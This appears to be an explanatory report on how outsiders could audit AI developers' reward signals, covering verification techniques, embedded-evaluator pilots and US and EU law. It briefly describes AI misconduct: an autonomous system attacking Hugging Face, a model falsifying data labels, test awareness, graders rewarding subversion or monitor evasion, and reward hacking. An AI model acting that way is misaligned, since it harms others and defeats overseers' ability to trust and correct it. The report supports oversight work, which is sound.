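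The auditor therefore needs evidence that the logged data produced the trained model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) call a procedure that provides such evidence a "proof of training data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. One approach is to save checkpoints during training and have someone repeat randomly chosen steps. If the logged data and settings don't lead from one checkpoint to the next, the log is wrong. Forgery is still a concern, and *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a successful forgery would make a model appear both trained and not trained on the same examples.

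In the largest demonstration, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a program on the trainer's own machines signs a record of every training step and repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. It caught nearly all data substitutions large enough to count as meaningful poisoning. But outsiders have to trust that the trainer can't tamper with the program, which the paper treats as an engineering assumption.

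No published test applies this system or *SciCheck* to reinforcement learning with a reward model. In principle, repeating a training step would show that the logged rewards produced the next checkpoint, and rescoring would show that those rewards came from the reward model the auditor saw. That these checks would work well together is an inference, and large reinforcement learning runs would be harder to repeat than the training in these experiments.

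### Checking scores without seeing the model

If a developer won't let the auditor run its reward model, it could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *VRMaaS*, that proves a score came from a reward model whose weights the developer had committed to. They also found that an ordinary proof stayed valid after six kinds of substitution in the details attached to it, such as which request the score belonged to. Their system ties those details to the proof.

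The proof covers only the steps after the text is converted to numbers, so it doesn't show that those numbers came from the logged answer. It also uses a simplified version of the reward model that agrees with the original on 93.5% to 99% of pairs, so that version's scores may not exactly match the training log. A valid proof also doesn't show that the reward model is unbiased, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge.

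Proving an entire training run this way is far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes per training step on an image-recognition network. The paper instead proposes proving how a committed model performs on questions that the auditor chooses afterwards. That could confirm a claim about the finished chatbot, but not which reward signal trained it.

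A simpler method uses secure hardware. Some processors can run a program in an encrypted area that even the machine's owner can't read, then sign a statement of what ran there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this to tie a test result to hashes of the model, test code and test data. The developer doesn't see the test data and the auditor doesn't see the model's weights, but both have to trust the hardware's maker.

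| System | What it connects | Largest model tested | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Logged training segments to the stated procedure | 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining |
| Liu and Sharma | Training data to the final model | 2 billion parameters | Training takes up to 1.19 times as long |
| Liao and colleagues | A score to a committed reward model | 8 billion parameters | 50 to 206 seconds per score |
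| Liang and colleagues | A test result to a committed model | 13 billion parameters, main operations only | 131 seconds per proof |
| Schnabl and colleagues | A test result to a model, test code and data | 8 billion parameters, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor |

Both methods are practical for a small sample. At the speeds Liao and colleagues report, proving 299 scores would take between 4 and 17 hours. In Schnabl and colleagues' set-up, rescoring 299 records of 500 tokens each would cost about $9 and take roughly 23 hours, or less if processing an existing answer is faster than generating one. Larger reward models would require more computation. Neither method shows that the developer used the scores in training.

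### What is practical now

Hashing, rescoring and reconciliation use existing tools. Redwood Research estimates that Anthropic could have noticed its 8% error in a few person-hours, and built a fairly reliable process for preventing such errors in a couple of person-weeks. Those are outsiders' guesses about internal work, and an outside auditor would also need time to understand the code. Apollo Research wants to pilot its proposal for outsiders to inspect reward models and training records. Proof of training data and zero-knowledge proofs are prototypes, and nobody has shown them working on a leading developer's full reward signal. Secure hardware could already run a small reward model.

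Developers can start publishing hashes of their reward models and logs before any of the rest is ready. If they don't publish the hashes during a run, an auditor who arrives a year later will have much weaker evidence that the files are the originals.

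## Arrangements that let outsiders inspect a private reward signal

A developer could publish its reward model, use it to score answers for researchers on request, let auditors work in a secure room, or host them at the company for weeks or months. OpenAI is trying the last of these in pilots with four outside organisations, announced in November 2026. These organisations should see more of OpenAI's training than outsiders usually do, but none of the published lists of what they can see mentions reward models or graders. One of the four is already in a public dispute with OpenAI over how much it can examine.

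### What each arrangement could establish

Publishing the reward model gives outsiders the most freedom. They can run any test of its scores, repeat each other's work and examine the network's internals without asking permission. But they can't tell whether the developer trained its chatbot with this model, or how much its scores affected the training.

A developer would give up less by releasing a retired reward model, and researchers could use it to measure how well findings about public reward models apply to private ones.

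A scored-query service keeps the reward model on the developer's servers and lets researchers submit pairs of answers for scoring. In a secure room, auditors use the developer's machines to run their own code on the reward model, labels and training logs, and the developer checks whatever they take out. Embedded evaluators can do the same kind of work for longer. They can also question staff and follow a training run as it happens, which helps when the audit covers a decision as well as a score.

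The table compares the options. The entries are judgments, since nobody has tested these arrangements against each other on a private reward signal.

| Arrangement | What an auditor could establish | What would stay unknown | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the reward model | Biases in its scores, and some of their causes inside the network | Whether and how the developer used it | Rivals copy it and attackers study it |
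| Publish a random data sample | How reliable the labels are and what they reward | What a reward model learned from them | Exposure of personal data and costly labels |
| Scored-query service | Length, style and group biases, and unlisted ones through repeated searches | Causes, and the other parts of the reward signal | Gradual copying through many queries |
| Secure room | Biases, label quality, and penalties that appear in code or logs | Decisions that nobody recorded | Auditors remember rubrics and methods |
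| Embedded evaluators | Why the developer changed a grader, as well as what the change did | Anything outside the agreed scope | Auditors learn about unreleased models and plans |

### The developers' objections

Developers have good reason to keep reward signals private. A rubric or a set of penalties can take months of failed training runs to get right, and it may fit on one page. A rival who learned it could skip most of that work. Confidentiality agreements help, but an auditor who later joins a rival will still remember what they read.

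The risk of exposing trade secrets is a strong reason not to publish rubrics, but a weaker reason not to show them to a few auditors, since the developer's own employees know the same secrets and can also change jobs. Many audits don't need the rubric. For example, an auditor can test for length bias from scores alone.

Copying is a risk even when the developer releases only scores. Under a limit of 1,000 pairs per team, 100 teams could pool 100,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on about 77,000. A rival with that many scores could train a rough copy and benefit from labels that the developer paid for.

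The service could reduce this risk by returning only the average score gap and its spread for each batch of 100 pairs. The 100 teams would then receive 2,000 numbers in total instead of 200,000. Auditors could still test for length bias, but they couldn't spot the strange individual answers that start a search for unlisted biases. A few vetted teams might therefore need the full scores.

Sharing a preference dataset poses a greater privacy risk than sharing a reward model's scores. Developers may collect preferences from users' private conversations, and removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous. Publishing the model's weights also carries some risk, since reward models can memorise individual comparisons. A scored-query test avoids most of this risk because the auditor writes the prompts and answers. To check the labels, an auditor could read a few hundred records in a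 secure room and leave with only the error rate.

Developers also worry that people or models will exploit a reward signal once they know how it works. With the weights, an attacker could search privately for harmful text that scores well. If the developer used a similar model to filter its chatbot's answers, the attacker could then try that text on the filter. Someone could also reverse the sign of a harmlessness score and train a model to be harmful, although anyone can already do something similar with the HH-RLHF data.

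A less obvious risk is that later models could read about their own graders. Højmark and colleagues found that whether a late checkpoint of o3 kept a promise depended strongly on what it had read about its grader. This suggests, but does not show, that a public description of a real grader might have a similar effect if it ended up in training data. The risk applies to audit reports as well as published weights, since a report that a grader rewards invented quotations could teach the next model to invent them.

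It is best to fix a grader before publishing the details of its flaws. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. The delay needs a fixed limit, or a developer could postpone a report indefinitely by saying the repair isn't finished.

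Together, these objections make a good case against publishing the weights of a reward model in current use, but they don't justify refusing to score a few hundred pairs.

### What OpenAI's four assessors will examine

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints of some models before release. Pressure for deeper access grew in 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published in September, Apollo Research argued that testing final models could not have caught the incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. It called for giving outside evaluators employee-level access.

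Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar pledge on September 12 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). On November 16, OpenAI named the four participating organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research; METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks.

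| Assessor | Question | Access described in public |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of interventions during training, monitoring systems and researchers |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | Relevant checkpoints, model outputs from training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run |
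| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What can a model's internals reveal about problems in a training run? | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |

Apollo Research's assessment comes closest to an audit of the reward signal. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They are to assess four claims, including that training "did not incentivize subversion" (as quoted by Mowshowitz). Checkpoints can show whether a model became more subversive during training, but to learn whether training rewarded subversion, the team would also need the scores that subversive answers received.

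None of the published access lists mentions reward models or graders. OpenAI's general description of the programme includes source code and training data, which could cover them, and the signed agreements may be more specific. METR will see outputs from the training run, but it is unclear from the description of its access whether each output comes with its score. With the scores, METR could check whether the misbehaviour it finds was rewarded in the run. It could also look for undisclosed penalties if the records listed the component scores as well as the total.

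Apollo Research includes reward signals in its definition of a training-run assessment, so its staff may well ask to see them. But OpenAI offers "selected" checkpoints and "relevant" training data, and those words leave room for disagreement about what Apollo should receive.

### Why critics say this isn't employee-level access

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce staff will have six weeks, starting in early December. They can ask for more access during that time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

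NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes further limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else contacts its team, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

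The approved list matters for a reward signal because the person who knows about a faulty grader may be an engineer nobody thought to include. If that engineer approached Apollo Research, OpenAI would find out, which could discourage the conversations an auditor most needs. Access to internal messages would also help, because an auditor can't ask about a grading error without some hint that it happened.

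Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. OpenAI may have retreated from the pledge, or the programme may be a step towards it.

### The dispute over Apollo Research's scope

By early December, Apollo Research and OpenAI were disagreeing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions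 while talks continued.

Both accounts could be partly true. Chen's reply concerned initial access, so OpenAI may have planned to start with one part of one model's training and add more later. Meinke complained that OpenAI treated that part as the full scope. OpenAI's announcement described two stages of work and promised several kinds of access for the first. Without the agreement and the correspondence, outsiders can't tell which side departed from the plan.

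The narrower scope would be a serious problem for the claims under assessment. Suppose Apollo Research examined only the coding stage of a model's reinforcement learning and found no reward for subversion. A grader in another stage could still have rewarded it, so the finding wouldn't support the claim that training as a whole didn't reward subversion. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale similarly judged the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

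EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research had said before the dispute that the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead anyway, which is defensible for a first attempt as long as it can describe the limits publicly.

### Who controls what the auditor publishes

Outside evaluators have often worked under stricter publication rules than those in the pilot. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. In October METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic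 redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's report. Their terms were agreed before the company announced its new policy on independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

In the new pilot, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can also tell readers if redactions significantly affected its conclusions. Transluce will also give the complete version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

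An audit report is much more informative when the auditor has the right to disclose redactions. Suppose half of all reward signals have a serious flaw, and an audit finds the flaw 80% of the time with no false alarms. A clean report then lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to about 17%. If the developer can delete findings without leaving a trace, every report looks clean and the chance stays at 50%, however good the audit was.

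A veto over the whole report does less damage if people know the audit took place, because they can ask why no report appeared. Auditors should therefore announce an audit before they start it, as the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot have done.

The pilot's rules bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That may be reasonable for an unreleased chatbot, but developers of private systems almost never release their reward models, so the same rule would stop a reward-model auditor from publishing anything. The agreement would need an exception for graders used to train a released model.

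Under the other rule, Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI staff say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is sensible because an employee can be sincerely wrong about what a grader could see, but its effect depends on what else the auditor can access. If an engineer mentions that a grader read a model's private reasoning, an auditor with the grader's inputs could verify this in an afternoon, while one without them would need OpenAI to confirm it before publishing.

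### Choosing and paying the auditor

When a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because it could lose the next contract over a harsh report. Transluce isn't accepting payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI has to approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

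Refusing payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent, because access to a leading developer's models is valuable to a research organisation and the developer can withdraw it. Transluce hopes to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027, and the two sides haven't settled the details. Apollo Research has also published joint research with OpenAI, which makes it better at the work but gives it a relationship to protect. Apollo's willingness to complain in public suggests that this pressure has limits.

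According to the description Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's findings are instead mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it doesn't fit the definition of a third-party audit well because Goodfire answers mainly to OpenAI.

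Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, and OpenAI's protocols for the pilot cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. As a stronger safeguard, developers would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would use it to hire the auditors. The developer could still reject a person for a stated security reason, but couldn't choose the auditor it expected to be most sympathetic.

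### The terms of the examination

An agreement to audit a reward signal should define its scope by what affected training. The wording "every component that contributed to the total reward in this run, in every version used" is harder to narrow than "relevant training data". Once the scope is set, METR's arrangement with OpenAI is a useful model. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR can set its own priorities within it and decide what to look for next, subject to agreed access and resources.

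Auditors also need to see the results of earlier tests before choosing later ones. A search found the triple-space bias in a Skywork reward model only by trying variations on an earlier test, so a fixed list of tests submitted in advance would probably have missed it. The agreement could allow, for example, 5,000 pairs per version of each grader, submitted in as many rounds as the auditor wants.

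Time limits can leave an audit inconclusive. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra model. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its outputs expressed suspicion of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples. Apollo Research concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates weren't substantial evidence either way. Test awareness is less likely to affect an audit of a reward model, but three days would still leave little time to follow up a surprising score.

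The auditor must be free to report refusals. Transluce plans to list what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will record its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, proposes reporting principles for all kinds of evaluators, partly to make their results easier to compare. For a reward signal, the list of refusals might be the most informative part of the report, because a finding of "no undisclosed penalty" means much less if the developer refused to show the grading code.

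Disputes need a quick decision from someone outside the company's management. Transluce can take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee is independent of management but still part of OpenAI's governance. An outside arbitrator would be more credible if both sides trusted them with secrets. A two-week dispute would use up a third of a six-week pilot, so if the auditor can't continue working during the dispute, the agreement should extend the audit by the same amount.

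Good terms don't help if a developer can decline to sign them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, might not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

### A few insiders or many outsiders

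Embedded evaluators can see far more than outside researchers, but there are few of them. Apollo Research's team inside OpenAI will have only six people. A scored-query service could admit hundreds of researchers, including speakers of dialects that no one on a small team speaks and specialists who would recognise subtle medical or legal errors.

Using many outside teams helps most when the right test is hard to think of. Suppose a reward model has a strange bias, and each team has a 10% chance of looking for it. With 20 independent teams, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. An embedded team would have to be exceptionally good to match that. But the teams wouldn't be fully independent, and if they all ran the same standard tests, the chance might be little better than 10%.

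Twenty teams with access only to the reward model could not find an undisclosed penalty in another grader, but one person with the training logs might find it in a day.

Giving many outsiders access also makes it harder for the developer to influence the results. The developer may not invite back an embedded team that publishes an embarrassing finding, but it would be harder to exclude a critic unnoticed from a service with published admission rules. However, secrets are harder to protect among hundreds of people than among six, so the larger group should get scores but not logs.

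The two kinds of access work best together. Outside researchers might discover that a private reward model gives higher scores to answers with specific false details, as Wang and colleagues found with a public one. An embedded auditor could then check that the service was running the reward model used in training, count how often such details appeared in the training run, and see whether another grader penalised them. The auditor could do this without showing the researchers any training records.

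## What laws require developers to show

No law in force in the EU or the United States gives outside auditors a right to test a developer's reward signal. The EU comes closest, because its regulators can demand a description of what a model is designed to optimise for and then examine the model. American laws concern catastrophic risk, and the audits they require check whether a developer followed its own safety rules, so an auditor could complete an audit without learning what the training rewarded.

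Some of these instruments are voluntary, and others have yet to take effect. The EU's AI Act already applies to makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the power to evaluate models under its *Article 92* dates from 2 August 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) is also in force. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) begin in 2028. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models and a White House accord with six companies are voluntary. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is only a bill.

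| Instrument | Who may look | At what | Does it reach the reward signal or preference data? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Documentation, the model, source code | Partly, through the stated training objective and data | A summary of the training data |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators the developer appoints | The model and supporting information | Possibly, through training data | Summaries of safety reports, where needed |
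| California SB 53 | No outside examiner | State officials receive summaries and incident reports | No | A safety framework and a report on each model |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside examiner | State officials receive summaries and incident reports | Not yet, but the regulator may add reporting duties | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Materials needed to check compliance | Only if the developer's own commitments involve it | A redacted audit report |
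| White House accord | An auditor the developer hires | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Hired auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Materials, records, staff and systems | Where it bears on catastrophic risk | Redacted reports |

### What EU regulators can demand

The EU AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation ready for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, and its *Annex XI* lists what the documentation must include. Developers must describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". They must also describe where the training data came from, how they selected and filtered it, and how they looked for biases. If a model poses systemic risk, meaning it could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental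 rights or society, they must also describe alignment and fine-tuning.

A full answer about optimisation would list every component of the reward signal and its weight, but the annex requires only as much detail as suits the model's size and risk. The Code of Practice's documentation form includes a sample answer that covers preference training in one sentence. An auditor would learn about as little from it as from the one-sentence sample answer in Stanford's transparency index.

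The wording also concerns what the developer intended. Nobody designs a reward model to favour triple spaces or padded answers, so an accurate description could omit both. An audit of a reward signal looks for such differences between what the signal was meant to reward and what it actually rewards.

It is unclear how far the data requirements cover preference datasets. With direct preference optimisation, the labelled pairs train the chatbot itself, so they are plainly training data. When the pairs train a separate reward model, a developer could argue that they aren't data used to train the chatbot. That argument would be weak because the labels shape the chatbot either way, but no court has settled the question.

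The European Commission can evaluate models as well as request documents. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* gives the two grounds for an evaluation: checking compliance when the information the Commission has requested is insufficient, and investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a scientific panel. Under its implementing regulation, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The draft of those rules also covered model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

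Source code could show how a developer combined its graders. It is less clear that the Commission could also submit answers to a reward model, because its power covers access to the general-purpose model, and a developer doesn't sell its reward model. The Commission could reply that it can't check a statement about what the model optimises for without testing the reward model used to train it. That seems the better argument, but nobody appears to have tested it.

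Even on the broadest reading, this power allows investigations but does not establish regular inspections. Researchers have no right to request an inspection, even if they have a good test. The public sees little of the documentation. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but it serves another purpose, and a list of sources would not show which answers annotators preferred. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* presents the summary mainly as a subject of dispute between developers and copyright holders.

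The Code of Practice provides for more regular outside evaluation. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Evaluators should receive adequate access, which may include internal activations, written reasoning and training data. The word "adequate" leaves a lot to negotiation, so Charnock and colleagues proposed defined Access Levels. The developer also chooses the evaluators, who assess the model's risks rather than the graders used to train it.

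### Published promises in California and New York

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. For each new model, they must also publish its intended uses, summaries of the risk assessments, and how much outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently meet that last requirement by saying so.

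Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, certain unsupervised conduct or loss of control. A reward model that makes a chatbot less accurate for speakers of African American Language will never meet this definition. One that teaches flattery usually won't either, even if it harms thousands of users, because those harms occur in separate incidents.

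SB 53 does not require developers to describe a reward signal. An older California law, AB 2013, comes closer. It requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, including data used for fine-tuning, and to describe the types of labels in labelled datasets. A developer could probably comply by writing "human preferences between two answers", which would confirm that preference data exist without revealing their quality.

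SB 53's whistleblower protection may matter more for reward signals than its publication rules. If an engineer discovers that a grader rewards a model for evading its monitors, the developer can't punish the engineer for telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority. To be protected, the engineer must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that the company has broken the law. The protection doesn't cover telling an outside auditor or reporting an ordinary bias.

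New York's RAISE Act has almost the same publication rules, with an office in the state's financial regulator to administer them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the regulator may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. This difference could matter because New York could try to require a list of reward components by regulation, without a new statute. The state hasn't announced a plan to do so.

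Both states let developers redact trade secrets, which would often include a rubric or penalty. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

### Illinois's annual audit

A version of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, according to an Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* singles out mandatory audits as the notable difference between Illinois and the other two states.

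From 1 January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer still picks the auditor, so the auditor can still hope for another contract.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the task, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These terms resemble those of a secure room and would suit an inspection of grading code. But the law guarantees only access to materials and has no provision for interviewing staff or running tests.

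The auditor's report must describe the audit methods and the nature of the information reviewed. The developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days, and the copy given to state officials can also be redacted. A reader could at least learn whether the auditor looked at training records.

Some states are also beginning to regulate who can audit AI. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws from 2026. SB 813 starts a process for setting standards, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. Registration could keep out unqualified firms, but it could also discourage university teams, which have done most of the published work on reward models, if audits are defined broadly enough to include their work.

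### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord in September 2026, but it set no deadlines. Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

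The auditors are due a month before the standards they might audit against. The published commitments don't specify what the auditors may examine, so a company could keep its promise by hiring a firm to review only its policies. The dispute over what Apollo Research can examine at OpenAI shows how much the terms left open by the accord matter.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as referred to two House committees. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

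The bill has two kinds of review. Developers that have revenue above $50 million and spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need an annual audit of whether they comply with their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Auditors would have access to staff, systems and records.

Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety measures are adequate. Measures are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, and would have to describe any material limits on its access. Government officials could challenge a redaction as too broad.

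This is the strongest access that any of the American texts provides. If a developer relied on harmlessness training to prevent weapons assistance, a verifier could reasonably ask to test the reward model used in that training, but a verifier checking for length bias would have no similar grounds to ask.

King, a supporter of the bill at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes that licensed verifiers can change their methods without a change in the law. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audits. An earlier federal draft met more resistance, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

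The bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws it would displace. Generally applicable state laws would still apply. It is hard to tell from the summary whether a state could still require an audit of a reward model for unequal treatment of dialects, which would be third-party auditing of an AI developer but wouldn't concern catastrophic risk.

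### Auditing promises and auditing rewards

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to have a committee review the results before release. A compliance auditor reads the test logs and the committee's minutes, finds that both things happened, and passes the company. The company's reward model could still be scoring invented details above honest admissions of ignorance, and nothing in the auditor's task would lead them to find this.

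Conversely, a reward signal could pass every test for bias while the company skips the safety review it promised. The two audits need different evidence, and neither can replace the other.

They overlap when a developer makes a promise about its training. If a developer's framework commits it to keeping its graders from reading a model's private reasoning, an auditor in Illinois would need to see the graders' inputs. The auditor would then report an error like Anthropic's as a deviation. If another developer's framework didn't mention the subject, the same error would fall outside the audit.

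This gives companies a reason to promise little. A regulator could counter this by setting a minimum for what frameworks must contain, and the US House bill would require such rules within 180 days of enactment. The rules could, for example, require developers to list the components of the reward signal that they rely on to limit catastrophic risk, which would give compliance auditors something concrete to check.

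### The EU's vetted researchers

The EU has already tried another way of giving outsiders access to private company data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (2022) lets vetted researchers study systemic risks from very large online platforms and search engines. It doesn't give them access to AI developers' training data in general, but the procedure could be adapted:

1. Researchers apply to a national regulator, explaining why they need the data and how they will protect it. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding.
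2. If the regulator approves them, it sends the platform a reasoned request.
3. The platform has 15 days to seek changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative.
4. The researchers publish their results free of charge.

The company doesn't choose who studies it, which removes a main weakness of the voluntary arrangements. For a reward model, a request might cover scores on 1,000 pairs. A developer worried about copying of the model could offer average score gaps instead, and the regulator would decide whether those were enough.

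The rules that researchers needed to request non-public data took effect only in October 2025, three years after the EU adopted the Act. The Act also requires platforms to give researchers access to public data. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. A right to request scores could face similar delays, and developers would probably resist it too, since a reward model is more central to their business than a collection of public posts.

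This approach also has a gap, because researchers would need a regulator to check that the scores came from the reward model used in training. With platform data, they can usually tell for themselves whether the data resemble the platform they study.

### Should inspection be mandatory?

The main argument for a mandate is that the alternatives are weak. Outsiders can't reliably reconstruct a reward signal from a chatbot's behaviour, and a developer can narrow or end voluntary access at any time. A company may also be sincerely wrong about its own training, as the accidental grading of private reasoning showed. A common duty would also keep a company that opened its training to auditors from being at a disadvantage against rivals that refused.

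Cost is a weak reason for the largest companies to object to audits. Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for their simplest level of audit is $600,000. A developer at the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold spends an average of $333 million a year on AI, so the audit would cost less than 0.2% of that. Deeper audits cost far more, but a scored-query test doesn't need one.

The shortage of qualified auditors is more serious. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and that auditors need access to people more than they need documents. Krywko also reports that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit. If audits became mandatory before there were enough competent auditors, companies could be buying certificates that mean very little.

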